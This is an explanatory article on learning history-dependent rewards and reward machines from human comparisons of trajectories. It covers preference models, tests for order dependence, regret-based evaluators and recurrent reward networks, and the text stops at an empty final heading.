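# Learning history-dependent rewards and reward machines from comparisons of trajectories

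## What it means for a reward to depend on history

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that uses people's judgments to infer a numerical score for an artificial agent's behaviour. It is mostly used for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise that score, called the reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. It is hard to construct a reward formula based on the robot's sensor readings, but people can watch two attempts and pick the better one.

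Most methods that learn from comparisons of trajectories score each moment of behaviour separately and add up the scores. This does not work for some ordinary goals. For example, a robot that brings coffee deserves credit only if somebody asked for coffee earlier and has not yet received it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2019) use this example to show that if the robot's record covers only current requests and deliveries, it may learn to make coffee always or never, regardless of what the user wants, depending on how often people ask and how costly coffee is to make.

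At each step the environment is in a state $s$, the information the designers chose to record about the situation, and the agent takes an action $a$. The states and actions of one episode form a trajectory, and a contiguous piece of a trajectory is a segment. A step reward is the number the agent receives for one step. The return is the total over a trajectory or segment, usually the plain sum of its step rewards.

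### The standard recipe

Christiano and colleagues scaled up an approach that earlier researchers had tried on small problems, applying it to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds each and chose the better clip, called the two equally good, or declined to compare them. The researchers dropped the pairs that a contractor declined to compare and counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip.

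To these answers they fitted a neural network $\hat r(s,a)$ that assigns a number to a single step. The return of a segment $\sigma$ with $n$ steps is then

$$G(\sigma)=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\hat r(s_i,a_i).$$

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into the odds of winning a comparison, gives the probability that an evaluator prefers segment $A$ to segment $B$:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)}+e^{G(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G(A)-G(B))}}.$$

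Only the difference between the two returns matters. Equal returns give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with rating points in place of returns. Fitting the network means choosing $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss,

$$-\sum_{(A,B)}\big[\mu_A\log P(A\succ B)+\mu_B\log P(B\succ A)\big],$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the evaluator's votes: 1 and 0 for a clear choice, one half each for a tie. A prediction of 95 per cent costs about 0.05 if the evaluator agrees with it and about 3 if not. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much $\hat r$ as possible, while clips of the policy's latest behaviour go back to the evaluators for more comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for slips. They assumed a 10 per cent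 chance that the evaluator answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability between 5 and 95 per cent however far apart the returns are.

Recent papers still use this recipe almost unchanged. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which transfers preferences from one robot task to another, starts from the same summed rewards, formula and loss. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a temperature parameter in the formula to represent how noisily an annotator chooses. The only serious alternative to summed reward is regret, which is roughly how far the behaviour in a segment falls short of the best available. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) names these as the two mainstream accounts of how people compare segments. Regret changes the quantity that the evaluator adds up, but the underlying reward is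 still assigned to single steps.

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) identify two assumptions in the formula above. The first is that the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action, which makes it a Markov reward. The second is that every step counts equally in the sum. Their model drops both assumptions and reduces to the formula if both are restored. Either assumption can fail without the other. For example, an evaluator might score each second of a clip without considering what came before, but let the most vivid second dominate the verdict. Strictly speaking, history-dependence is a failure of the Markov assumption.

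### The key and the treasure

Suppose an agent must collect a key before a treasure earns any reward, and the designers record only the agent's position. Reaching the key is event *k*, and reaching the treasure is event *t*. A step at the treasure earns 1 if the agent already has the key and 0 otherwise. This example simplifies a task from *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022). In that task, the agent wanders about a square for 100 steps, and every step inside a treasure zone earns 1 once the agent has passed through a key zone.

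A ring of four positions is enough to show the difficulty. The agent always moves around it in the same order: west passage, key, east passage, treasure, then the west passage again. Trajectory A visits west, key, east, treasure. Trajectory B visits east, treasure, west, key. Anyone who understands the task prefers A.

But A and B contain the same four positions, once each, with the same action at each position. Any reward that depends only on position and action therefore adds up to the same return for both. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives each trajectory a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and the loss on this comparison cannot fall below $\log 2$, about 0.69. Neither more comparisons nor a larger network would lower that limit.

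### Rewards over whole histories

The usual model of an environment in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward function $R: S\times A\to\mathbb{R}$. A non-Markovian reward decision process changes only the reward function, which becomes

$$R:(S\times A)^*\to\mathbb{R}.$$

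The star stands for all finite sequences, so the reward at a step may depend on everything that has happened up to and including that step. The environment's transitions remain Markovian.

Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, credit the model to a 1996 paper by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove. Their planning examples include a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, and goals that deserve a reward only the first time an agent achieves them. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, define a reward as Markov if any two histories that end in the same transition earn the same reward for it. They give the example of a self-driving car with a reward that is not Markov. The car earns 1 on reaching its destination if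 it obeyed the right-of-way rules along the whole route, and 0 otherwise, though the last few metres look the same in both cases.

A policy for such a process has to map histories to actions. In an open room with a key and a treasure, the right move from a given position may be towards either one, depending on what has already happened. However, a function over all histories is infeasible to learn. Gaon and Brafman call it too complex for practical use because of its infinite structure, and they restrict themselves to rewards with a finite description.

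### The memory state

A more manageable form replaces the full history with a summary that the model updates at every step. Early and colleagues write the return of a trajectory $\tau$ as

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}R(s_i,a_i,h_{i+1}),\qquad h_{i+1}=d(h_i,s_i,a_i).$$

Here $h$ is the memory state, $h_0$ is its fixed starting value and $d$ is the rule that updates it. The update comes first at each step, and the reward then uses the new value. For the key and the treasure, $h$ starts at 0. The rule $d$ sets it to 1 at the key and otherwise leaves it alone. The reward equals $h$ at the treasure and 0 everywhere else. The two trajectories on the ring now come apart:

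| Step | A: position | $h$ after update | Reward | B: position | $h$ after update | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | west passage | 0 | 0 | east passage | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | key | 1 | 0 | treasure | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | east passage | 1 | 0 | west passage | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | treasure | 1 | 1 | key | 1 | 0 |

A has a return of 1 and B a return of 0, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73 per cent probability that A is preferred. A larger reward at the treasure would bring that probability closer to 100 per cent.

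The memory-state form can represent any return function if $h$ is the entire history so far, because each step's reward can then be the amount by which that step changes the return of the trajectory up to that point. The form therefore limits the possible return functions only if $h$ is restricted to something small.

The pair $(s,h)$ can now serve as the state. The environment moves $s$ with the same probabilities as before, and $d$ updates $h$ deterministically. The reward depends on $s$, $a$ and the updated $h$. Since the current pair and the action determine the updated $h$, the reward depends only on that pair and action. Thiébaux and colleagues make this precise by matching each feasible sequence of original states to exactly one feasible sequence of expanded states, with the same probabilities and the same reward at every stage. A policy that uses only the current expanded state therefore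 has the same value as the matching history-dependent policy in the original process, and standard solution methods apply. They note that a goal rewarded only once adds a single bit to the state. The key also needs one bit, which turns the four positions on the ring into eight states.

Whether a reward is non-Markovian therefore depends on the chosen state. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) say in *Reward Machines* that the rewards they study may be non-Markovian over the environment's states but are Markovian over pairs of an environment state and a memory state. In early Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues let the reward depend on the preceding four observations, so it was history-dependent relative to one screen image and Markovian relative to a stack of four. They added in a footnote that a recurrent network could take in the whole sequence. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian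 Reward Models* (2020) argues that non-Markovian tasks are "more the norm" than Markovian ones. This is best read as a claim about the states that people usually record, since a designer with perfect foresight would have included the key in the state.

Gaon and Brafman hold that extra state variables can always make the reward Markovian, "except for pathological cases". A memory with finitely many values is more limited. Toro Icarte and colleagues give counting visits to a place, with no upper bound, as an example of something a finite machine cannot do. If episodes last at most 100 steps, a counter needs no more than 101 values, so a finite machine can count the visits but may need many states.

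A stricter condition is that the memory must not affect the environment's dynamics. Early and colleagues describe it as a second system that "spectates" on events without intervening. If the key also opened a door, the agent's next position would depend on whether it had the key, and the recorded positions would no longer have Markovian dynamics. The problem would then be partially observable, which is a harder class. Memory can help there too. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), adding the state of a suitable finite machine to the agent's observation makes the whole environment Markovian, but such a memory has to track more than the reward.

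Three kinds of model could store the fact "key collected". A recurrent network passes a vector of numbers from step to step and learns its own update rule. It would store the fact as a region of the vector's space, and in the best network that Early and colleagues trained on their key task, the vectors with and without the key formed separate groups. A finite-state machine would store the fact as one of two states, with *k* moving the machine from "no key" to "key" and *t* earning a reward only in "key". A reward machine is a machine of this type. A temporal-logic formula such as "the treasure now, and the key at some earlier step" refers to the past directly, and translating it into an automaton that tracks it provides the memory, as in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017).

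### A missing fact or a changing evaluator

A reward can depend on history in two ways. The first is that the recorded state can omit something an evaluator can learn from the video, such as whether the agent has the key in the key example. The second is that earlier events can affect the evaluator. Kim and colleagues point out that people see a clip in sequence, so an early event can influence how they rate a later one. Early and colleagues add moods, contrast effects and the peak-end rule, which is the tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its last. One of their examples is a holiday-planning agent that learns from customers' star ratings. Even with a complete record of the holiday, the rating would still depend on the order of events, because the customer changed during the holiday.

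Fitting the reward is the same mathematical problem whether the history dependence comes from a fact missing from the state or from a change in the evaluator, and Early and colleagues call the choice between these two explanations a matter of taste. The choice matters more when someone has to act on the fitted reward. If a fact is missing, recording it makes the reward Markov again. If the evaluator changes, Early and colleagues leave open whether the agent should maximise the biased total, and so save its best work for the peak and the end, or the total that the person would reach by weighing every moment equally. The comparisons are not enough to decide this, but they may help to tell the two explanations apart, since whether the agent has the key does not depend on who is watching, while mood does.

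The experiments of Early and colleagues address only missing facts. On all five tasks, programmed evaluators tracked elapsed time or where the agent had been, and labelled trajectories with exact returns, which carry far more information than comparisons. Human evaluators who see short clips may be missing facts themselves, since a clip of one or two seconds may begin after the agent has picked up the key.

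## Deciding whether the task needs a history-dependent reward

A reward that depends only on position and action cannot express the task with the key and the treasure. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied how far this difficulty extends. They separate the task, which is what a designer wants, from the reward, which is one way to convey it to an agent. They then define a task in three ways:

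- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must give all of them the highest value from the start state and every other policy a lower value.
- A partial ordering of policies. The designer ranks some policies above others and may leave the rest unranked.
- A partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. This is the closest match to what an evaluator supplies by comparing trajectories.

The value of a policy is its expected return. The return here is discounted, so each reward is multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. For each of the three definitions, Abel and colleagues prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward expresses.

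### A task with no Markov reward

Their counterexample needs two states and two actions. The agent acts once in state $s_0$ and once in state $s_1$, and the task is to choose a different action each time. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the rewards for actions 1 and 2 in $s_0$, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the rewards for the same actions in $s_1$. The four possible trajectories have these returns:

| Actions | Verdict | Return |
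|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | good | $x_1+\gamma y_2$ |
| 2, then 1 | good | $x_2+\gamma y_1$ |
| 1, then 1 | bad | $x_1+\gamma y_1$ |
| 2, then 2 | bad | $x_2+\gamma y_2$ |

The returns of the two good trajectories add up to $x_1+x_2+\gamma(y_1+y_2)$, and so do the returns of the two bad ones. Because the sums are equal, no choice of the four rewards can give both good trajectories higher returns than both bad ones, whatever the discount factor. A reward function with one bit of memory can, if it records the action taken in $s_0$ and gives a reward of 1 in $s_1$ for the other action.

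A more natural task with the same problem is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's coordinates. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes those four better than all the others.

Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and the share that one could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results show that the counterexample is not an isolated case, but they don't give the odds for a real project, because the tasks people care about are not random.

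### An algorithm that finds the reward or rules it out

For an ordering of trajectories, the algorithm turns each trajectory $\tau$ into a list of numbers $c(\tau)$, with one entry for each state-action pair. The entry is the sum of $\gamma^i$ over the steps $i$ at which the pair occurs, so without discounting it is a plain count. The return is then $c(\tau)\cdot R$, where $R$ lists the unknown rewards, and each judgment that $A$ is better than $B$ becomes a linear inequality:

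$$\big(c(A)-c(B)\big)\cdot R\ \ge\ \varepsilon.$$

The algorithm uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to look for the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest margin $\varepsilon$. If the largest margin is positive, the algorithm returns those rewards; otherwise it reports that no Markov reward exists. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. For tasks defined over policies, expected discounted visits replace the counts, so the designer must also know the environment's transition probabilities.

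In a small environment, someone could run the trajectory version of the program on recorded comparisons. The answer would be exact if the evaluator never made mistakes. But if the evaluator gives opposite answers to the same pair on two occasions, the program has no solution, even if their reward is Markov. Because people do make mistakes, their answers call for a statistical test. Even if the program finds a Markov reward, that reward may work only in the environment tested. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a Markov reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

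### When memory would not help

When no Markov reward can express a task, adding memory may not help. In another example from Abel and colleagues, the designer accepts one policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies produce the same trajectories, so no reward, with or without memory, can separate them.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks in three practical classes. In the paper, a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly. The ranking of imperfect policies matters because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. For any single deterministic policy that ignores history, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. Adding memory to the reward would help with only some of the tasks that Markov rewards cannot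 express.

*Multi-objective tasks* combine several rewards, such as one for speed and one for safety. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express such a task only if the objective amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards. It cannot express the objective of maximising the lower of the two expected returns. Suppose the agent chooses once between an action that earns 1 for speed and an action that earns 1 for safety. Always choosing the same action leaves the other return at 0, while a coin flip gives both an expected return of one half, so the objective favours the coin flip. Any single reward, even one that depends on the whole history, gives the coin flip the average of the two actions' values, which cannot exceed both. A history-dependent reward would be enough if the designer instead cared about the lower of the two totals within each episode.

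*Risk-sensitive tasks* favour a reliable outcome over a gamble with a higher average. Skalse and Abate's example is a choice between a certain return of 5 and a 50 per cent chance of 11, otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected return is higher, at 5.5, but an agent that maximises the expected square root of the return prefers the safe option, by 2.24 to 1.66. No Markov reward has returns equal to the square root of another's. Skalse and Abate prove that if $\gamma$ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory alike, one return is a straight-line function of the other. A reward with memory can express the preference if the memory state holds the running total, because the reward at each step can then be the increase in the square root of that total. The theorem covers trajectories that the environment makes impossible. If these are left out, Skalse and Abate note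 that a Markov reward can reproduce any transformation of the return in a tree-shaped environment, where the state already reveals the path that led to it.

*Modal tasks* concern what the agent could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them with a Markov reward. No single Markov reward expresses the task in every environment, and making the reward depend on history would not help, because the missing information is about the environment's transitions.

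### Swapping the order of events

These proofs apply to tasks that are already stated. If only an evaluator's answers are available, a test based on the ring of four positions can use pairs of trajectories that contain the same state-action pairs, the same number of times, in a different order. As on the ring, an undiscounted sum of Markov rewards must predict a 50/50 preference for every such pair.

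Suppose evaluators make 100 such comparisons and favour key-then-treasure in 90 of them. The log-likelihood of a model is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual answers, and a value closer to zero is better. For any Markov reward it is

$$100\log 0.5=-69.3.$$

A history-dependent model can predict 90 per cent, which gives

$$90\log 0.9+10\log 0.1=-32.5.$$

The one-bit memory from the key example reaches this value if a treasure after the key earns $\log 9$, about 2.2, instead of 1. This one extra parameter improves the log-likelihood by 36.8. The Akaike criterion, a common rule against overfitting, requires an improvement of 1 per extra parameter. A recurrent network adds thousands of parameters, so it should be judged on comparisons not used to train it.

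The test does not need many answers when the effect is strong. If evaluators were indifferent, 15 or more out of 20 independent answers would favour the same order about 4 per cent of the time. The answers should come from different pairs and preferably different people, since one person's repeated verdict on one pair is closer to a single observation. Which clip appears on the left should be random, because otherwise a habit of clicking left could be mistaken for history dependence.

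A good way to build the pairs is to use loops. In one clip, the agent starts at a crossing, takes a loop via the key back to the crossing, and then takes another via the treasure and returns again. The other clip shows the same two loops in the opposite order. Both clips then start and end in the same state and contain the same transitions, so the test remains valid when the reward also depends on the next state.

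### Where the test fails

Discounting can make the returns of the two trajectories differ. On the ring, trajectory A reaches the key at the second step and the treasure at the fourth, while trajectory B reaches them in the opposite order. If the passages earn nothing, the discounted returns differ by $(\gamma-\gamma^3)(k-t)$, where $k$ and $t$ are the rewards for the key and the treasure. At $\gamma=0.9$, a Markov reward that values the key about 13 points above the treasure predicts the 90 per cent preference for A. This reward fits the answers but misrepresents the task, since an agent free to move about would prefer to stay at the key.

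Adding a step counter to the state has a similar effect. "Treasure at step 4" and "treasure at step 2" become different states, so a Markov reward function can reward one and not the other. A model that weights late steps more heavily than early ones can also do this. Its rewards may be Markov, but it violates the second assumption that Kim and colleagues identified, that all steps are weighted equally.

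One control tests for a discount, a clock and a fixed weighting of steps. It uses three loops of equal length, one passing the key, one the treasure and one nothing. The first comparison is between key-treasure-empty and empty-treasure-key. The second replaces the treasure loop in both clips with another empty loop. The treasure occupies the same steps in both original clips, so under any of the three models it contributes equally to each, and removing it does not change the predicted preference. If the key matters only because of the treasure, removing the treasure should eliminate the preference.

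The environment may also rule out one of the orders, which is sometimes harmless. If a locked door keeps the agent from the treasure until it has the key, a plain reward for reaching the treasure is enough. A simulated robot poses a harder problem when its state includes exact joint angles and velocities. Such states almost never repeat, so the pairs match only approximately, and a flexible Markov reward network can exploit the small differences. The only option then is to compare models on held-out pairs.

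A result near 50 per cent does not prove that the reward is Markov either. Suppose a robot should clean two rooms, and the record includes its position but not which rooms are clean. The order of cleaning doesn't matter, so swapping it reveals no preference, but a second visit to the same room is worth less than the first. The arithmetic of the two-state counterexample gives a test for this case. Under an undiscounted Markov sum, the return for visiting both rooms is exactly halfway between the returns for visiting room 1 twice and room 2 twice. If evaluators prefer the mixed trajectory to both of the others, such a sum cannot represent their preferences.

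### Cheaper fixes

A positive result means that the state is missing something, but it does not yet justify a recurrent network or a reward machine. Abel and colleagues ask whether a history-dependent reward also requires changing the state. If so, a designer might as well start by changing the state.

The easiest fix is to record the missing variable in the state. Someone who suspects that the reward depends on the key can add a "has key" bit, refit the ordinary Markov model and score it on the swapped pairs. In the example above, a log-likelihood near -32.5 would mean that the bit accounts for the whole effect, while one still near -69.3 would mean that it was the wrong bit to add.

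Adding a counter of elapsed steps to the state suits tasks with deadlines. For example, Abel and colleagues mention a trajectory ordering that favors reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or a subgoal in under twenty. The counter can express these time limits, but it multiplies the number of states by the length of the episode. It does not record whether the agent has the key, though it can appear to do so in data where the agent always gets the key early.

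Stacking recent frames, as Christiano and colleagues did for Atari, requires guessing the delay but not the variable. A stack of four frames covers a cause up to three steps back. The key may come dozens of steps before the treasure, and a stack that long gives the reward model a large, mostly irrelevant input. Frame stacking is therefore sensible for velocities and other short-lived facts. A learned memory becomes worth considering when the delay is long or inconsistent and nobody can name the variable.

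### Regret as a rival explanation

Evaluators may also depart from summed reward for a reason unrelated to memory. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions in a segment. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected return available from state $s$, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ there and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a segment is

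$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big[V^*(s_i)-Q^*(s_i,a_i)\big],$$

and the Bradley-Terry formula applies with regret in place of return, so that the segment with less regret is more likely to win. If the outcomes of actions are certain, the sum simplifies to $V^*(s_0)-\big[G(\sigma)+V^*(s_n)\big]$, where $s_n$ is the state in which the segment ends. The evaluator then takes account of where the agent began and where it ended up, as well as what it earned on the way.

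In one illustration, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In a second clip, a car starts out about to crash and escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because only the scrape is penalised, but the second has lower regret. If people judge the clips by regret, a reward function of single states and actions is enough to explain why they choose the escape, though an analyst might conclude that they chose it because they remembered the danger at the start.

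Knox and colleagues tested the idea on subjects recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The subjects learned a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards in dollars, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects remained. The researchers knew the true reward, so they fitted only its scale and measured the average loss on held-out answers. The loss was 0.62 with summed reward and 0.57 with regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50/50. The typical probability given to the actual answer (the geometric mean) was therefore about 54 per cent with summed reward and 57 per cent with regret. This gain is small for each comparison, but it adds up to about 90 points of log-likelihood over all 1,812.

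Regret also helped when the reward had to be learned. With small training sets, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model did. With large training sets, both models always led to near-optimal policies.

The regret formula adds up a function of the current state and action, just as summed Markov reward does. It therefore predicts 50/50 on order-swapped loops too, provided there is no discounting. This gives a way to separate the explanations when the task's reward is known:

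| Comparison | Summed Markov reward | Regret under the same reward | Summed reward with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same loops, key first or treasure first | 50/50 | 50/50 | key first |
| Equal rewards so far, one clip ends nearer the goal | 50/50 | nearer the goal | 50/50 |

The comparison in the second row is no longer informative when the reward is unknown. The bracketed term in the regret formula depends only on the current state and action, so a flexible Markov network can learn its negative as a reward. Regret can therefore explain why a Markov model that uses the task's stated reward predicts badly, but not why a history-dependent model would predict better than a well-fitted, unrestricted Markov model. The two effects can also occur together. If an evaluator who knows that the agent needs a key judges its decisions by regret, the judgments will depend on a fact that the recorded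 state leaves out.

### Evidence from human evaluators

Much of the evidence for history-dependent models comes from simulated evaluators. Early and colleagues found that the performance of their recurrent models declined gradually as they added noise to the labels, and said the next step was to test the models with human labels.

Kim and colleagues did use human labels. They themselves compared three-second clips of simulated robots, giving between 100 and 1,000 answers per dataset. On the same answers they trained a Markov network, an LSTM (a recurrent network), and their own transformer, which uses attention to draw on earlier steps. They then trained a policy on each learned reward and scored each policy on the benchmark's own task.

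*Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) reran the Markov baseline on eight of the twelve datasets, with more careful tuning and extra training examples cut from the labelled clips. The table averages the scores by type of task. For the mazes and the walking robots, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. For the robot arm, the score is the percentage of successes.

| Tasks | Markov | LSTM | Transformer | Markov, retuned |
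|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mazes | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.3 | not run |
| Four walking and hopping datasets | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 87.8 |
| Four robot-arm datasets | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 79.7 |

In the original results, the transformer outscores the Markov baseline by 29 points in the mazes, 21 in locomotion and 2 on the robot arm. The LSTM, which also has memory, outscores the baseline by only 4 in the mazes and trails it by 4 on the arm. After retuning, the Markov model beats the transformer's published average on both groups where the two can be compared, and beats its published score on five of the eight individual datasets. Much of the original locomotion gap came from one hopping dataset, where the first Markov baseline scored 11.6 and the retuned one 70.2, though both varied widely between runs. The comparison is slightly unfair to the transformer, which nobody retuned, but these eight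 datasets still provide no sound evidence that human judgments required memory.

*Inverse Preference Learning* did not cover the mazes, so the transformer's advantage there is harder to dismiss. But Kim and colleagues also ran all three models on answers from a program that added up the benchmark's Markov rewards, so these answers had no history dependence. In the mazes the transformer scored 50.0 and the Markov network 26.3, almost the same gap as with human answers. The transformer must have been better for a reason other than history dependence in the answers, and Kim and colleagues suggest that it used the history to produce a reward that is easier to learn from.

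They also report that people often disagreed with the scripted evaluator, and attribute this to the context of the behaviour. In one of their examples, the script ranks the robot closer to the goal higher, while the person prefers the other robot because the first has flipped over. Since a single frame shows that a robot is upside down, this sort of disagreement is evidence that the benchmark's reward is incomplete, which a better Markov reward could fix.

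Their best evidence for a reward with memory is a hopping robot taught to do double backflips with 300 human answers. The reward has to track the number of rotations, which a single frame does not reveal, and an agent trained with a Markov reward failed to learn the trick. However, this is one demonstration on a task chosen because it needs a count, and adding a rotation counter to the state would have been a simpler remedy to try.

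Both papers judge the reward models by the policies trained on them, so neither measures how much better a history-dependent model predicts people's choices. Kim and colleagues also picked their pairs at random from recorded behaviour, so the two clips in a pair would almost never have the same contents in a different order. A few dozen comparisons of swapped loops would give more direct evidence of whether the task needs a history-dependent reward than another round of policy scores.

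## Fitting a recurrent reward model to episode and segment labels

If the swapped loops show that evaluators care about the order of events, but nobody can name the variable missing from the state, a recurrent network can learn both the memory update $d$ and the reward $R$ from the evaluators' labels. This is difficult because each label covers a whole trajectory. An evaluator who gives an episode 40 points does not say which steps earned them or which earlier events made those steps valuable.

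### A trajectory as an ordered bag

Multiple instance learning deals with labels of this kind. The data come in bags of instances, and only the bags have labels. In pathology, for example, a bag can be a scan of a tissue sample, and its instances are small patches of the scan. A doctor has marked the scan as healthy or cancerous, and the model must learn which patches show cancer. The simplest methods treat the patches as independent and ignore their order.

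Early and colleagues point out that learning a reward from rated trajectories has the same structure. The trajectory is the bag and its state-action pairs are the instances. The rating is the bag's label, and the step rewards are the instance labels that nobody supplies. This bag is ordered, because the memory passes from one step to the next and shuffling the steps could change their rewards. Given $N$ trajectories with ratings $G_i$ and lengths $T_i$, the fit chooses the reward $\hat R$, the update $\hat d$ and the starting memory $\hat h_0$ that minimise the squared error

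$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(G_i-\sum_{t=0}^{T_i-1}\hat R(s_{i,t},a_{i,t},\hat h_{i,t+1})\Big)^2.$$

Early and colleagues used an LSTM for the memory. This is a recurrent network whose learned gates control how much of the old memory vector it keeps at each step and how much new information it adds. They considered transformers and graph networks a less natural fit because neither carries a single memory forward in time.

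### Four architectures

Early and colleagues compared four networks. Each has a feature extractor that turns a state-action pair into features and a head that turns its input into a prediction.

In the Markov baseline, the head predicts each step's reward from that step's features alone, and the network adds up these rewards to predict the return. On the key task, the baseline has to give each position in the treasure zone one fixed value, whether or not the agent has the key.

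The embedding-space LSTM, an existing design for multiple instance learning, reads the whole trajectory and passes only the final memory vector to the head, which outputs the return. The network can now take history into account, but it no longer produces step rewards. Early and colleagues recover them afterwards by running the head on the memory vector after every step. They treat each output $g_t$ as the return so far and take the difference,

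$$\hat r_t=g_t-g_{t-1},\qquad g_0=0.$$

If the head outputs 12 after step 40 and 13 after step 41, the reward for step 41 is 1. The method's weakness is that training compares only the final output with a rating. If every training trajectory lasts 100 steps, no label constrains what the head outputs after step 40.

The instance-space LSTM fixes this by applying the head at every step and using its output as that step's reward. The predicted return is the sum of these rewards, so training on the error in the return adjusts them directly.

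The head still receives only the memory vector, so that vector has to encode both whether the agent has the key and whether it is at the treasure now. The fourth network adds a skip connection that joins the features of the current step to the memory vector before the head, so the memory only needs to store what the current step does not show. In the largest version, the head receives 64 features and 2 memory numbers.

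### Results with simulated ratings

Early and colleagues tested the networks on five tasks. In four of them, the agent moves about a square for 100 steps and the state records only its position:

- **Key** is the task with the key and the treasure.
- **Timer** charges 1 for each step in the treasure zone during the first 50 steps and pays 1 afterwards.
- **Moving** has a treasure zone that slides left and right.
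- **Charger** pays more for each step at the treasure the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone, up to a maximum of 1.

In the fifth, **Lunar Lander**, a craft must spend 50 steps on its landing pad, then take off and hover until the episode ends, no later than step 500.

A program supplied all the ratings, which were exact returns. Each of the four smaller datasets held 5,000 trajectories of random actions, filtered to include a range of outcomes. The table gives the mean squared errors on held-out trajectories for the Key task, averaged over ten repeats.

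| Network | Error in return | Error in step reward |
|---|---|---|
| Markov baseline | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Embedding-space LSTM | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Instance-space LSTM | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| LSTM with skip connection | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The typical error falls from about 2.8 points of return to between 0.6 and 0.7. The three LSTMs' return errors are too close to rank, given standard errors of 0.06 to 0.08, but their step rewards differ much more. The embedding-space LSTM predicts returns far better than the Markov baseline, but its step rewards are hardly more accurate.

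On Timer, the embedding-space LSTM had a step-reward error of 101.8, compared with 0.263 for the instance-space LSTM. The true rewards there are always -1, 0 or 1, so predicting 0 at every step would give an error of at most 1. Yet the embedding-space LSTM had a lower return error than the instance-space LSTM, so a good fit to the ratings is not evidence that its step rewards are usable. It did better on a toy problem with bags of 10 to 20 instances, where its step-reward error was 0.244, compared with 0.954 for the Markov baseline and 0.026 for the instance-space LSTM. The varying bag lengths may have helped, because training then corrects the head's output at several points in a sequence.

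The network with the skip connection had the best average results for both returns and step rewards. However, Early and colleagues gave every LSTM a memory of two numbers because they knew in advance that two would be enough. Someone who didn't know how much memory a task needed would have to try several sizes and compare them on held-out labels.

Training was also unreliable on Lunar Lander. Many runs stalled at a return error of about 2.1 (on returns divided by 100), and the published averages cover only the best five of ten runs. Early and colleagues chose those five by step-reward error, which requires the true reward to calculate. Stalled runs would still be recognisable without it from their poor fit to the ratings, so restarting training several times is a practical precaution. The stalled networks also predicted more negative rewards, offset in the sum by larger positive ones, although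 the true rewards on this task are never negative.

To imitate mistakes by evaluators, Early and colleagues swapped ratings between trajectories on the four smaller tasks. Except on the step rewards for Timer, the network with the skip connection did better than the Markov baseline with perfect labels until at least 30 per cent of its own labels were swapped. This suggests that the network can tolerate random mistakes. The test does not cover an evaluator who makes the same mistake every time, such as forgetting about the key, because the network would learn that mistake as part of the reward.

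### Training agents on the learned reward

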